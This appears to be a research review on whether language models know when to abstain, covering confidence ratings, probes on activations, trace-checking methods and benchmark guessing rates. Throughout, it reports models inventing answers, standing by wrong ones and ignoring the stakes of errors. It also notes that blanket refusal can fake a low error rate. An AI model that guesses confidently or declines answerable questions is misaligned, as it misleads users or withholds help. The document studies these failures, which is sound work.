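The warning matters more than the early stop. When its trace was stopped early without the warning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained only 26.1% of the time, and it made up answers more often than with no intervention (33.4% against 27.8%). Cutting off a circular trace forces the model to respond, and without guidance it often makes up an answer.

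Liu and colleagues also tested a version without the probe, in which the system asked the model for an intermediate answer at each pause and inserted the warning as soon as the model answered "I don't know". For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised abstention to 53.1%, close to the probe's result, but lowered accuracy on answerable problems from 61.9% to 58.1%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it raised abstention to only 41.6%, compared with 73.9% with the probe. The model's intermediate answers are therefore useful for deciding when to insert the warning, but its activations are more useful.

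None of the versions inserted the warning into every trace, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from detecting the flaw and how much from the stern instruction. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention, with little loss of precision, using only a system prompt that described when not to answer. Both results suggest that models can act on what they notice when told that abstaining is acceptable. But the two-stage method relies on a trained probe to trigger the warning, so the model still isn't acting on its doubt unprompted.

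### Making the trace part of the decision

Other researchers have built systems in which a separate step reads the trace before deciding whether to release the answer. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, start from the idea that a model facing an unanswerable question often answers a slightly different one. Their method, Trace Inversion, has three steps:

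1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The same model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it most likely came from.
3. The system compares the reconstruction with the original, and abstains if they don't match.

In one example, the original question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain enough information to answer. The question reconstructed from the model's trace asks who is *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which shows that the model had replaced a question of fact with one about stereotypes.

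The method decides whether the questions match by combining three tests in a vote. The first compares numerical representations of their meaning, the second asks the model itself, and the third uses a separate model to check whether the original supports the reconstruction. The first test works best on mathematics and general knowledge, where an invented detail changes the wording a lot, but it misses the subtle change in the Uber example.

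The researchers tested Trace Inversion with four models on nine datasets, three of which include unanswerable questions. They measured how often it made the right decision, which was to abstain if the model's answer would be wrong and to answer if it would be right. The five baselines were token-probability confidence, verbal confidence, asking the model to reflect on its answer, and two methods that get feedback from other models. Trace Inversion beat the best baseline in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, and by 8.7 percentage points on average. With gpt-oss-120b, it made the right decision 76.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the best baseline.

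The reported scores don't include a model that never abstains. Such a model makes the right decision whenever its answer is right, so its score equals its accuracy. With Trace Inversion, gpt-oss-120b scored 85.1% on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, the older Llama 3.3 70B answered over 97% of a selection of GSM8K problems correctly. If gpt-oss-120b is anywhere near as accurate, answering every question would have scored higher than any of the abstention methods on that dataset.

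Trace Inversion should also be better at detecting unanswerable questions than at detecting wrong answers to answerable ones. If a model understands a question but makes an arithmetic mistake, the right question can still be reconstructed from its trace, so the system will release the wrong answer. Consistent with this, the baselines scored 13 to 20 points lower on datasets with unanswerable questions than on other datasets in the same subject area, while Trace Inversion scored only 3 to 7 points lower.

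When Gourabathina and colleagues added a prompt to reason step by step, all five baselines got worse, by about two points each. The prompt may have changed the answers as well as the decisions about whether to abstain, but there is no sign here that a trace improves abstention unless the method makes specific use of it.

### Answering from memory or from a document

*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that targets probable mistakes in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The documents may contradict what the model learned in training, and either source may be wrong, so SABER estimates separately whether each will lead to a correct answer.

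SABER has the model write three reasoning traces using only its own knowledge and three using the document. The model then processes each trace again with a prompt to evaluate it. SABER records the activations over the reasoning text rather than asking for a verdict. It averages these activations across each source's three traces and combines them with activations from the question alone. Two small predictors, trained on answers marked right or wrong, use the result to estimate the chance that each source gives a correct answer. If both estimates are below 0.5, SABER abstains.

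The scoring gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for abstaining. Averaged over all questions:

score = share answered × (1 − 2 × error rate among answers)

A model therefore gains from answering only if it is right more than half the time. The table compares SABER with Implicit-SCR, which prompts the model to weigh the document against its own knowledge and is the strongest baseline for most of the models. The researchers also told the model it could reply "I don't know".

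| Model | Method | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Implicit-SCR | 59.8% | 28.8% | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SABER | 65.0% | 16.2% | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Implicit-SCR | 81.6% | 38.5% | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SABER | 58.5% | 12.9% | 43.4 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, SABER answered more questions and made fewer mistakes. On Qwen2.5-7B, it answered far fewer, which would lower the error rate of any method that can spot some mistakes. But when the researchers adjusted the threshold so that SABER answered as many questions as Implicit-SCR, its error rate was still 19% to 53% lower, depending on the model. Some other prompts rarely led the models to abstain. With Explicit-SCR, which prompts the model for explicit judgements, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97% of the questions, more than half of them wrongly.

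SABER was trained on thousands of marked answers and the prompts used none, so the comparison favours SABER. The comparison also doesn't show how much the traces contribute. Accuracy was on average 2.8 points lower with only the activations from the question than with only those from the second pass. But only the second pass included the document, so some of the difference may come from the document and not from the reasoning about it. The four models were small and had no special reasoning training, and their traces were step-by-step answers written on request.

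### Retrying instead of abstaining

A model that doubts its answer can also try again instead of abstaining. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving each of 100 problems. Higher confidence was generally associated with more correct answers. But the models did not consistently write longer traces when they were less confident, and several wrote shorter ones.

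The researchers built a harness, a program that runs around a model and controls what it does next. Before solving a problem, the model rates its confidence by intuition, with no calculation allowed. After writing its reasoning and an answer, it rates its confidence again with both in view. A small classifier, trained on the ratings and results from the 100 problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or have the model try again. When it tries again, the model sees its earlier answers, its ratings and its reasons for them, but not the earlier traces. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a model compares their reasoning and picks one.

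The harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, using an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four independent attempts at every problem and having a model choose among them gave 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own solution gave 52.4%.

More attempts would raise accuracy to some extent even if the ratings were useless. To test this, the researchers used a separate set of 100 problems and replaced the classifier with random decisions, keeping the number of attempts the same. Accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 47.0% for the full harness, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few problems. The answers accepted at the first attempt are better evidence that the ratings are useful. With the classifier, 76.7% of these were right, compared with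 42.6% with random decisions. A system that abstained where this one retries would therefore give far fewer wrong answers, though it would also lose the right answers that the retries produce.

The ratings seem to work mainly by identifying hard problems. Sonnet 4.6's second rating varied much more across problems (standard deviation 0.270) than across attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048). Choosing the attempt with the highest rating gave 44.0% accuracy on the 100 problems, the same as making a single attempt. For this reason, the researchers hide the ratings from the model that makes the final choice. Weighted voting gave similar results, with signals from the trace doing little to identify the right attempt at a question.

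It is also unclear how much the trace adds to the first rating. In most of the nine models, the rating after solving separated right answers from wrong ones better than the rating before, but Gemini 3 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.818 before solving to 0.737 after. These figures are rough because each comes from 100 problems, but they show that writing and seeing a full solution doesn't guarantee a more informative rating.

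### How often newer models guess

Most of the models in these abstention experiments are now well behind the best available. Figures for late 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in more than 40 topics run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The test mainly concerns the second reason to abstain, because its questions have known answers that a model may not know. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

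The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it is the share on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis also ranked it second by share of questions answered correctly, so knowing a lot doesn't stop a model from guessing. In late October, the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

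These differences have large practical effects. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, a model with a guessing rate of 59% answers about 24 incorrectly and abstains on 16, while a model with a rate of 4% answers about two incorrectly and abstains on 38.

However, a low rate doesn't show that a model can detect its own errors. A model can get a low rate by declining almost every question, because the measure doesn't penalize it for declining questions it could have answered correctly. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led on the firm's net score at the time. These figures come from an earlier version of the test. In October, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, and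 most models' net scores fell.

The guessing rates also can't show whether traces help models abstain. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon differ in their knowledge, their reasoning, and how their developers trained them to handle uncertainty, and any of these could explain the gap. Changing the effort setting of a single model wouldn't isolate the trace's effect either, because it also changes the answers. A better test would be to run a commit-or-abstain experiment like Kumaran's with and without the trace.

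## When a model rereads its answer and trace, does its verdict follow correctness?

A reasoning model's verdict on its own answer follows correctness only weakly. Kumaran had four reasoning models reread their answers and traces and decide whether to stand by each answer or abstain. On every benchmark, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but they still stood by most of their wrong answers. The confidence they had stated earlier usually predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

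### From answering to committing

The method grew out of a study of models that answered without reasoning. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. It got 69% of the questions it answered right, compared with 64% when it had to answer them all, and its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. But because the second round repeated the whole question, the model could change its answer as well as decide whether to give one, though GPT-4o still ranked its original choice highest of the four real options in 82% of cases.

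Kumaran's later commit-or-abstain experiment removes this problem by keeping each answer fixed while the model rates its confidence and decides whether to commit. At both steps, the reasoning models saw the question, their answer and their trace. They rated their confidence using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The decision prompt left out this rating and included a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is "better to be safe than sorry". The models had to reply with a single letter, but Kumaran does not say whether the reasoning models could think again first.

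The four reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B with reasoning turned on. Each model answered a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the hardest questions in SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions with free-form answers. This gave 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Standing by wrong answers

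The table shows how often each model abstained after a right answer, then after a wrong one.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA, hard | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% → 29.2% | 3.8% → 25.9% | 6.8% → 19.3% | 7.1% → 22.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.6% → 13.2% | 2.6% → 17.7% | 7.6% → 16.4% | 7.0% → 26.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.5% → 17.2% | 2.2% → 10.5% | 4.1% → 12.0% | 13.5% → 23.5% |
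| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6% → 29.8% | 3.3% → 29.2% | 11.5% → 31.0% | 38.9% → 46.8% |

Abstention is more frequent after wrong answers in all 16 cases, by 4.7 to 25.9 percentage points, so the decision does carry some information about correctness. For a yes-or-no decision, this difference converts directly into an AUROC, counting ties as half:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (abstention rate after wrong answers − abstention rate after right answers)

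The decisions' AUROCs for correctness range from 0.52 to 0.63. In the same 16 cases, the AUROC of the confidence the models had stated earlier ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 and was higher than the decision's in every case. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because two letters can distinguish fewer levels of confidence than ten labels.

The practical benefit of these decisions is small. On SuperGPQA, gpt-oss-120b got 56.5% of the questions right. Abstaining on a fifth of the questions raised its accuracy on the rest to about 62%. On HLE, Qwen3-235B got 9% right, and abstaining on a quarter of the questions raised its accuracy on the rest to about 11%. It kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers.

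Some of the HLE figures are rough. The results for gpt-oss-120b cover only 285 of the 500 questions, and the model got about 20 of those right, so the 38.9% in the table could easily be several points too high or too low.

The models may also have been recognizing hard questions, with little ability to tell whether a particular attempt had failed. Each model answered each question only once, so the data cannot separate these two abilities.

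A model can judge its answers about as well without a trace. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions without reasoning, then reread each answer and say whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. That 30-point difference is larger than any in the table, although the questions were different and the prompt asked about correctness directly. Among wrong answers, Gemma's stated confidence predicted whether it would accept the answer (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did no better than guessing (0.48).

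### The decision–truth gap

To compare how closely confidence follows the decision and how closely it follows the truth, Kumaran calculates two AUROCs for the same set of answers and subtracts one from the other:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

On MMLU-Pro, for example, gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence predicted the model's later decision (AUROC 0.96) better than it predicted correctness (AUROC 0.77).

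| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA, hard | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.16 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.13 | +0.18 | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.08 | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.25 |

The gap is positive in 15 of the 16 cases, and in 13 of them the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero. The median gap is 0.16. The exception is Kimi K2 on HLE, where the model rated nearly all its answers very highly, leaving little variation that could predict correctness.

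Kumaran also tested four models without reasoning, on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. The gap for ratings on the ten-label scale was positive for all eight pairs of model and benchmark, from 0.05 to 0.26. The gap for token-probability confidence was much smaller, and was within 0.06 of zero for six of the eight pairs.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand behind its answer, and that this disposition also shows up in the decision. The ratings were still informative about correctness, since they separated right answers from wrong ones at least slightly better than chance in every case.

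### Could a simple cutoff produce the gap?

A positive gap alone does not establish this, because a model that bases its decision on its confidence will show a gap even if that confidence reflects only evidence about correctness. The model in the earlier scoring example gave 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.4. It was perfectly calibrated, and its confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. The decision–truth gap is then 0.21, larger than Kumaran's median.

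Kumaran raises this objection and sets out two explanations of stated confidence to test against each other:

- evidence only: confidence = evidence about correctness + noise
- evidence and commitment: confidence = evidence about correctness + a tendency to commit that is unrelated to correctness

In both, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a cutoff, which produces a gap. To distinguish them, Kumaran uses token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence, because it was the better guide to correctness in the models without reasoning. For each model, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability. The residual is the model's stated confidence minus this prediction. For example, if the line predicts 0.8 for an answer and the model states 0.9, the residual is +0.1.

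If the extra link between stated confidence and the decision came from evidence that token probabilities miss, the residual should also predict correctness. In the models without reasoning, the residual predicted abstention in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (median AUROC 0.49). In a few cases, answers whose ratings were unusually low given their token probability were right more often than others, although the model was also more likely to decline them.

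Kumaran ran the same analysis in reverse, removing from token-probability confidence whatever it shared with stated confidence. The remainder predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63), so the models' decisions also reflected some evidence that their stated confidence did not reflect.

The residual test is good evidence that something other than evidence about correctness links stated confidence to the decision, but weaker evidence that the link is a tendency to commit. Kumaran expects that if confidence were only evidence plus noise, the residual would predict neither the decision nor correctness. But the model would apply its cutoff to the noisy confidence, so the residual could still predict the decision. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.7 in each of two answers, noise turns these into 0.8 and 0.6, and the cutoff is 0.7. The model commits to the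 first answer and abstains on the second. The residuals of +0.1 and −0.1 predict the decisions perfectly but are unrelated to correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran attributes to commitment.

Random noise is an unlikely explanation, however, because the models stated their confidence and made their decisions in separate calls, and the decision prompt didn't include the earlier rating. Whatever the two have in common must arise each time the model reads the same question and answer. It could be a stable mistake about the evidence, such as overrating any answer that sounds familiar, or a readiness to commit, and either would have the same consequence for a user who relies on the rating.

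When Kumaran dropped the warning about being safe from the decision prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained positive in nearly every case. Kumaran tested this version only on the models without reasoning.

### Why the test is weaker for reasoning models

The residual analysis needs a good measure of the evidence, and token probabilities are a poor one after a long trace, because the conclusion stated in the trace makes that answer look certain. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran therefore cut each trace at 95% of its length, asked the model for its current answer, and recorded the probability of each option. On SuperGPQA, confidence measured this way separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.52), so Kumaran used the complete trace instead.

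Even so, the measure was available in only seven of the 16 cases, because the tested versions of Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b did not provide the necessary probabilities. For Qwen3-235B, the AUROC of the token probabilities was only about 0.55 on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. Subtracting a measure barely better than guessing removes little, so most of the model's information about whether its answer was correct would remain in the residual.

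Kumaran therefore ran a different analysis for the reasoning models, removing the effects of both token-probability confidence and correctness. Stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its ability to predict abstention, measured as AUROC above 0.5. The link between stated confidence and abstention could still depend largely on evidence about correctness, because whether an answer is right is a poor substitute for the evidence the model had. In the invented example with 100 answers, 30 are wrong. The model gives 24 of these a confidence of 0.4 and declines them, and gives the other six 0.9 and stands by them. Removing the effect of correctness leaves this difference in place, so confidence keeps all of its ability to predict abstention, even though it reflects only evidence about correctness.

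A more telling test removes only the token probabilities and checks whether the residual predicts correctness. Kumaran reports this test for the models without reasoning but not for the reasoning models. So for reasoning models, the gap is well established but its explanation is not. Their stated confidence might contain a tendency to commit, or it might mostly be evidence to which the models apply a cutoff.

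A measure taken over the whole trace might be a better stand-in, but Kumaran leaves such measures to future work, and it is not obvious which one to use. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested a popular score that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average. Across 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems, the score mostly measured trace length, and it did not predict correctness once Mallappa controlled for length. Braun and colleagues' plain average of token confidence, by contrast, still predicted correctness among traces of similar length.

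### The decision in Gemma's activations

Kumaran also looked for the decision inside two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, while they answered SimpleQA questions without reasoning. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) had suggested where to look. It found that Gemma 3 forms the basis of its confidence rating at the first token after its answer, before it is asked for one. When the researchers took the activations at this position from a low-confidence question and inserted them into a high-confidence one, the model's stated confidence dropped, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged.

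Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations at this position, which comes before the prompt about committing. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, and the other predicted whether its answer was right. The abstention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 from combining all the model's measured confidence signals. The correctness probe reached only 0.66. With activations from the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the abstention probe reached 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears after the model has read the options and its answer.

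The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is partly expected. Gemma's own processing produces its decision, so its activations could in principle predict that decision perfectly. Whether its answer is right also depends on facts the model may not have learned, which no probe can recover from its activations.

In Gemma 4, the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction). Kumaran takes this as a sign that the model represents the decision and correctness separately. However, Gemma 4's decision to abstain was almost unrelated to correctness. It abstained after 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, the smallest difference among the eight cases without reasoning. Two directions that predict nearly unrelated outcomes should have little in common. The Gemma 3 results are more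 persuasive, because that model's abstention rates differed by 13 points and its probes still relied on nearly perpendicular directions (−0.025). Its probes' AUROCs, 0.95 and 0.64, were similar to Gemma 4's.

A probe trained on correctness can also end up following the model's commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the start of a conversation, then kept the probe fixed as the conversation continued. Its output moved with the answer the model kept.

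Finally, Kumaran tested whether changing Gemma 4's activations would change its decision whether to abstain. The experiment used the direction that separates high stated confidence from low, after removing the part shared with token-probability confidence. Pushing the activations towards low confidence just before the decision made the model abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Pushing along the part of the token-probability direction not shared with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both kinds of confidence.

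These experiments show that in Gemma 4, something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision to abstain. But neither Gemma model wrote a trace, so the results cannot show whether a reasoning model's decision comes from a similar state formed after the answer or from its trace.

### A decision that ignores the stakes

A model whose decisions follow its confidence may still choose a poor cutoff. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. A right answer earned one point and abstaining earned none. With a penalty of λ points and a confidence of c, the expected score from answering is:

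c − λ × (1 − c), which is above zero only when c > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points, a model should therefore answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% confident. The models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose and almost never abstained. On HLE with penalties of 10 or more, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 made decisions consistent with its stated confidence only 12% of the time. If a program had applied the formula to the model's confidence ratings, the model's average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, would have improved from −0.61 to −0.03.

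This is compatible with Kumaran's results, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. A model that abstains on its least confident 5% of answers will have a high AUROC for abstention even if the penalty is high enough that it should abstain on 90%. The tasks also differed, since Kumaran's models made a separate decision about a finished answer after a strongly worded warning, while Wang and colleagues' models chose between answering and abstaining when they first saw the question.

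In the last phase of the four-phase study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given cutoff, and the models abstained more often as the cutoff rose. However, they did not apply the cutoff precisely. When GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a cutoff of about 46%, even though the instruction called for an answer. Gemma 3 rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt.

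Stated confidence and abstention are not always strongly linked, either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that the two were only weakly consistent across ten versions of open models, which mostly gave confidence ratings near the top of the scale. On average, the models also withheld more correct answers than they would have if they had abstained equally often, but on the answers they judged least likely to be true. This second result depended on how the researchers identified abstentions, because some models rarely declared one in the first sentence of a reply.

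### Does the trace change the verdict?

Kumaran's methods section mentions a "trace condition", which suggests there may have been a version without the trace, but neither the main text nor the supplement reports one. The study therefore shows what the model's decisions track when it can see the trace, but not whether it would have decided differently without it.

One model, Qwen3-235B, took part with its reasoning both on and off, which allows a rough comparison using the same weights.

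| Benchmark | Reasoning | Accuracy | Abstention after right → wrong answers | AUROC of stated confidence for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Off | 64.8% | 6.8% → 13.1% | 0.557 |
| SimpleQA | On | 81.2% | 7.6% → 13.2% | 0.535 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 43.2% | 18.1% → 40.5% | 0.645 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 87.1% | 2.6% → 17.7% | 0.692 |

On SimpleQA, the model's decisions to abstain are about equally informative with reasoning on or off. On MMLU-Pro, the comparison depends on the measure. Turning reasoning on shrinks the difference between the abstention rates for wrong and right answers from 22 percentage points to 15, but raises the ratio between them from about two to about seven. Accuracy also doubles, so the decisions concern very different sets of answers, and the mistakes that remain after a long trace may be harder to spot.

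Some evidence from medical questions suggests that a trace can help. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 evaluate each answer option using its own reasoning. Its confidence separated correct judgements from incorrect ones more clearly than in an "implicit" setting without that reasoning, and the judgements it did not abstain from were more accurate. But the model was still working out which option was right, so the reasoning could change its judgements as well as its confidence in them.

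## Does a model judge its own trace better than another model would?

A model usually judges its own answers no better than another model of similar ability does, and a stronger model often judges them better. On factual questions, however, a model's internal activations hold slightly more information about whether it will answer correctly than other models' activations do. Most of the experiments used short answers or questions alone, so there is less evidence about long reasoning traces.

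### What another reader lacks

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, computes activations at each token of a text using only its weights and the tokens up to that point. Software normally stores some of these activations to save time, but running the model on the same text again would reproduce them, apart from tiny rounding differences. A model that returns to its trace therefore has no memory of writing it beyond what it can recompute from the text.

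Another model can read the same words, but it processes them with different weights. Suppose Llama writes a birthday that it learned poorly in training. The sentence may look as confident as any other, even though Llama's activations at the date differ from those for a date it learned well. Qwen's activations on the same sentence reflect what Qwen learned about the birthday. Llama has privileged knowledge if its activations contain information about its own accuracy that an outside observer such as Qwen cannot get from the text.

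Having the same weights can also be a handicap. If Llama learned the wrong birthday in training, it will still have the wrong birthday when it checks its answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, write a model's judgement of an answer as a probability:

P_θ(answer is right | question, response, answer)

Here θ denotes the judging model's weights. The researchers see no obvious reason why the judgement should be more accurate when θ also produced the response.

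A model's activations also depend on where the trace appears. If the conversation continues, the text before each token of the trace is unchanged, and so are the activations. If someone pastes the trace into a new prompt, different text comes before it, so the activations differ from those the model had when it wrote the trace, even though the words are the same. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured a change of this kind by putting the same mistake in the model's own turn of a conversation and then in the user's turn. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations at the end of the mistake shifted in a similar direction across three sets of problems.

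### Predicting another model's mistakes

Xiao and colleagues tested for privileged knowledge by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's answers were right. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Each predictor was trained on about 10,000 graded answers and then judged about 3,500 others. One version received the question and the full written response, and the other received only the question.

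| Predictor | Whose answers | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Its own | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B's | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B's | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Its own | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When shown the response, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, with 84.4% accuracy compared with 80.7%. A model that knows the right answer can spot a wrong one regardless of which model wrote it, and Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage to its greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%.

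When the response was removed to reduce the effect of this knowledge, the two models predicted Llama's correctness about equally well, with accuracies of 78.2% and 77.6%. A predictor that called every answer right would also score about 78%, so these accuracies are not informative on their own. The AUROCs show that the predictors learned something from the questions.

Averaging the AUROCs gives a fairer test of privileged knowledge, because each model appears once as predictor and once as target in every average, so differences in their general ability largely cancel out. When the predictor sees only the question, the average is 0.755 for models judging their own answers and 0.743 for models judging each other's, a very small advantage for self-prediction. When the predictor also sees the response, the averages are 0.813 and 0.830, a small disadvantage for self-prediction.

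Training could have hidden a model's natural ability to judge its own answers, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without that training. The average AUROC over the published grid was 0.685 when models judged their own answers and 0.694 when they judged other models' answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, but its AUROC was lowest on its own, at 0.794 compared with 0.819 to 0.844 on the others'.

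The same study tested something few others have, whether a written response carries information beyond the question and the final answer. Xiao and colleagues trained some predictors on the question and the chosen option, and others on the question and the full response. The predictors trained on the full response were more accurate. However, most of the responses were short. They averaged 198 tokens, although some mathematical ones ran to over 1,000.

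A model can also learn to predict its own correctness from other models' answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from itself and seven other models, and it predicted its own correctness better than a version trained only on its own answers (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835). It was trained on about eight times as many examples, which may explain some of the gain. But the other models' answers could help only because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

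### When models succeed and fail together

This overlap makes privileged knowledge hard to detect. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. A probe that perfectly predicted whether the second model would succeed would also be right about the first model on those 80 questions, without access to the first model, and wrong on the other 20.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models from among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. They trained probes to predict each model's correctness either from its own activations or from another model's. On the full test sets, the probes that used a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

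The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Each model's own activations were more informative than the other models' activations on all three factual datasets, but had no advantage in mathematics.

The factual advantage, which Ashuach and colleagues put at about 5%, is smaller than it sounds. It is the share of the distance to a perfect AUROC that the model's own activations closed:

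share closed = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

When the analysis also included activations from the larger Qwen3-32B, the original three models' own probes beat the best outside probe by only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect AUROC, which implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same calculation puts all three models' own probes between about 0.50 and 0.57 on the factual datasets. So on questions where the models disagree, even a model's own activations only weakly predict whether it will be right.

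These figures are averages over several layers of the network, and some individual layers did better. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and generally grew after that. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage reflects each model's attempt to recall the fact. Whether a model has memorized a birthday depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is largely visible in the problem itself.

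Testing only on questions where the models disagree also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. A probe on Gemma's activations may partly detect whether Gemma can answer the question correctly. That signal helps predict Llama's success when the models agree but makes the predictions worse when they disagree. The advantage of probing a model's own activations is still evidence that they contain information specific to that model, but some of the advantage may come from this effect.

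All the probes used activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so the study doesn't test whether a model can judge its own trace better than another model can. This matters most for mathematics, because activations at the end of the question may contain no sign of an arithmetic slip the model will make several lines into its working. The model could still be better than another model at recognizing that slip afterwards.

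### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

If models knew their own abilities in detail, differences in their confidence should predict differences in their results. For example, when Claude is confident about a question and Gemini is not, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to get it right. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, and scored its answers separately.

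In their yes-or-no judgements on factual questions, the models broadly agreed about which questions were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to seem before they answered "no". But on questions where the models' answers or judgements were mixed, this shared ranking was only weakly related to how many of them succeeded.

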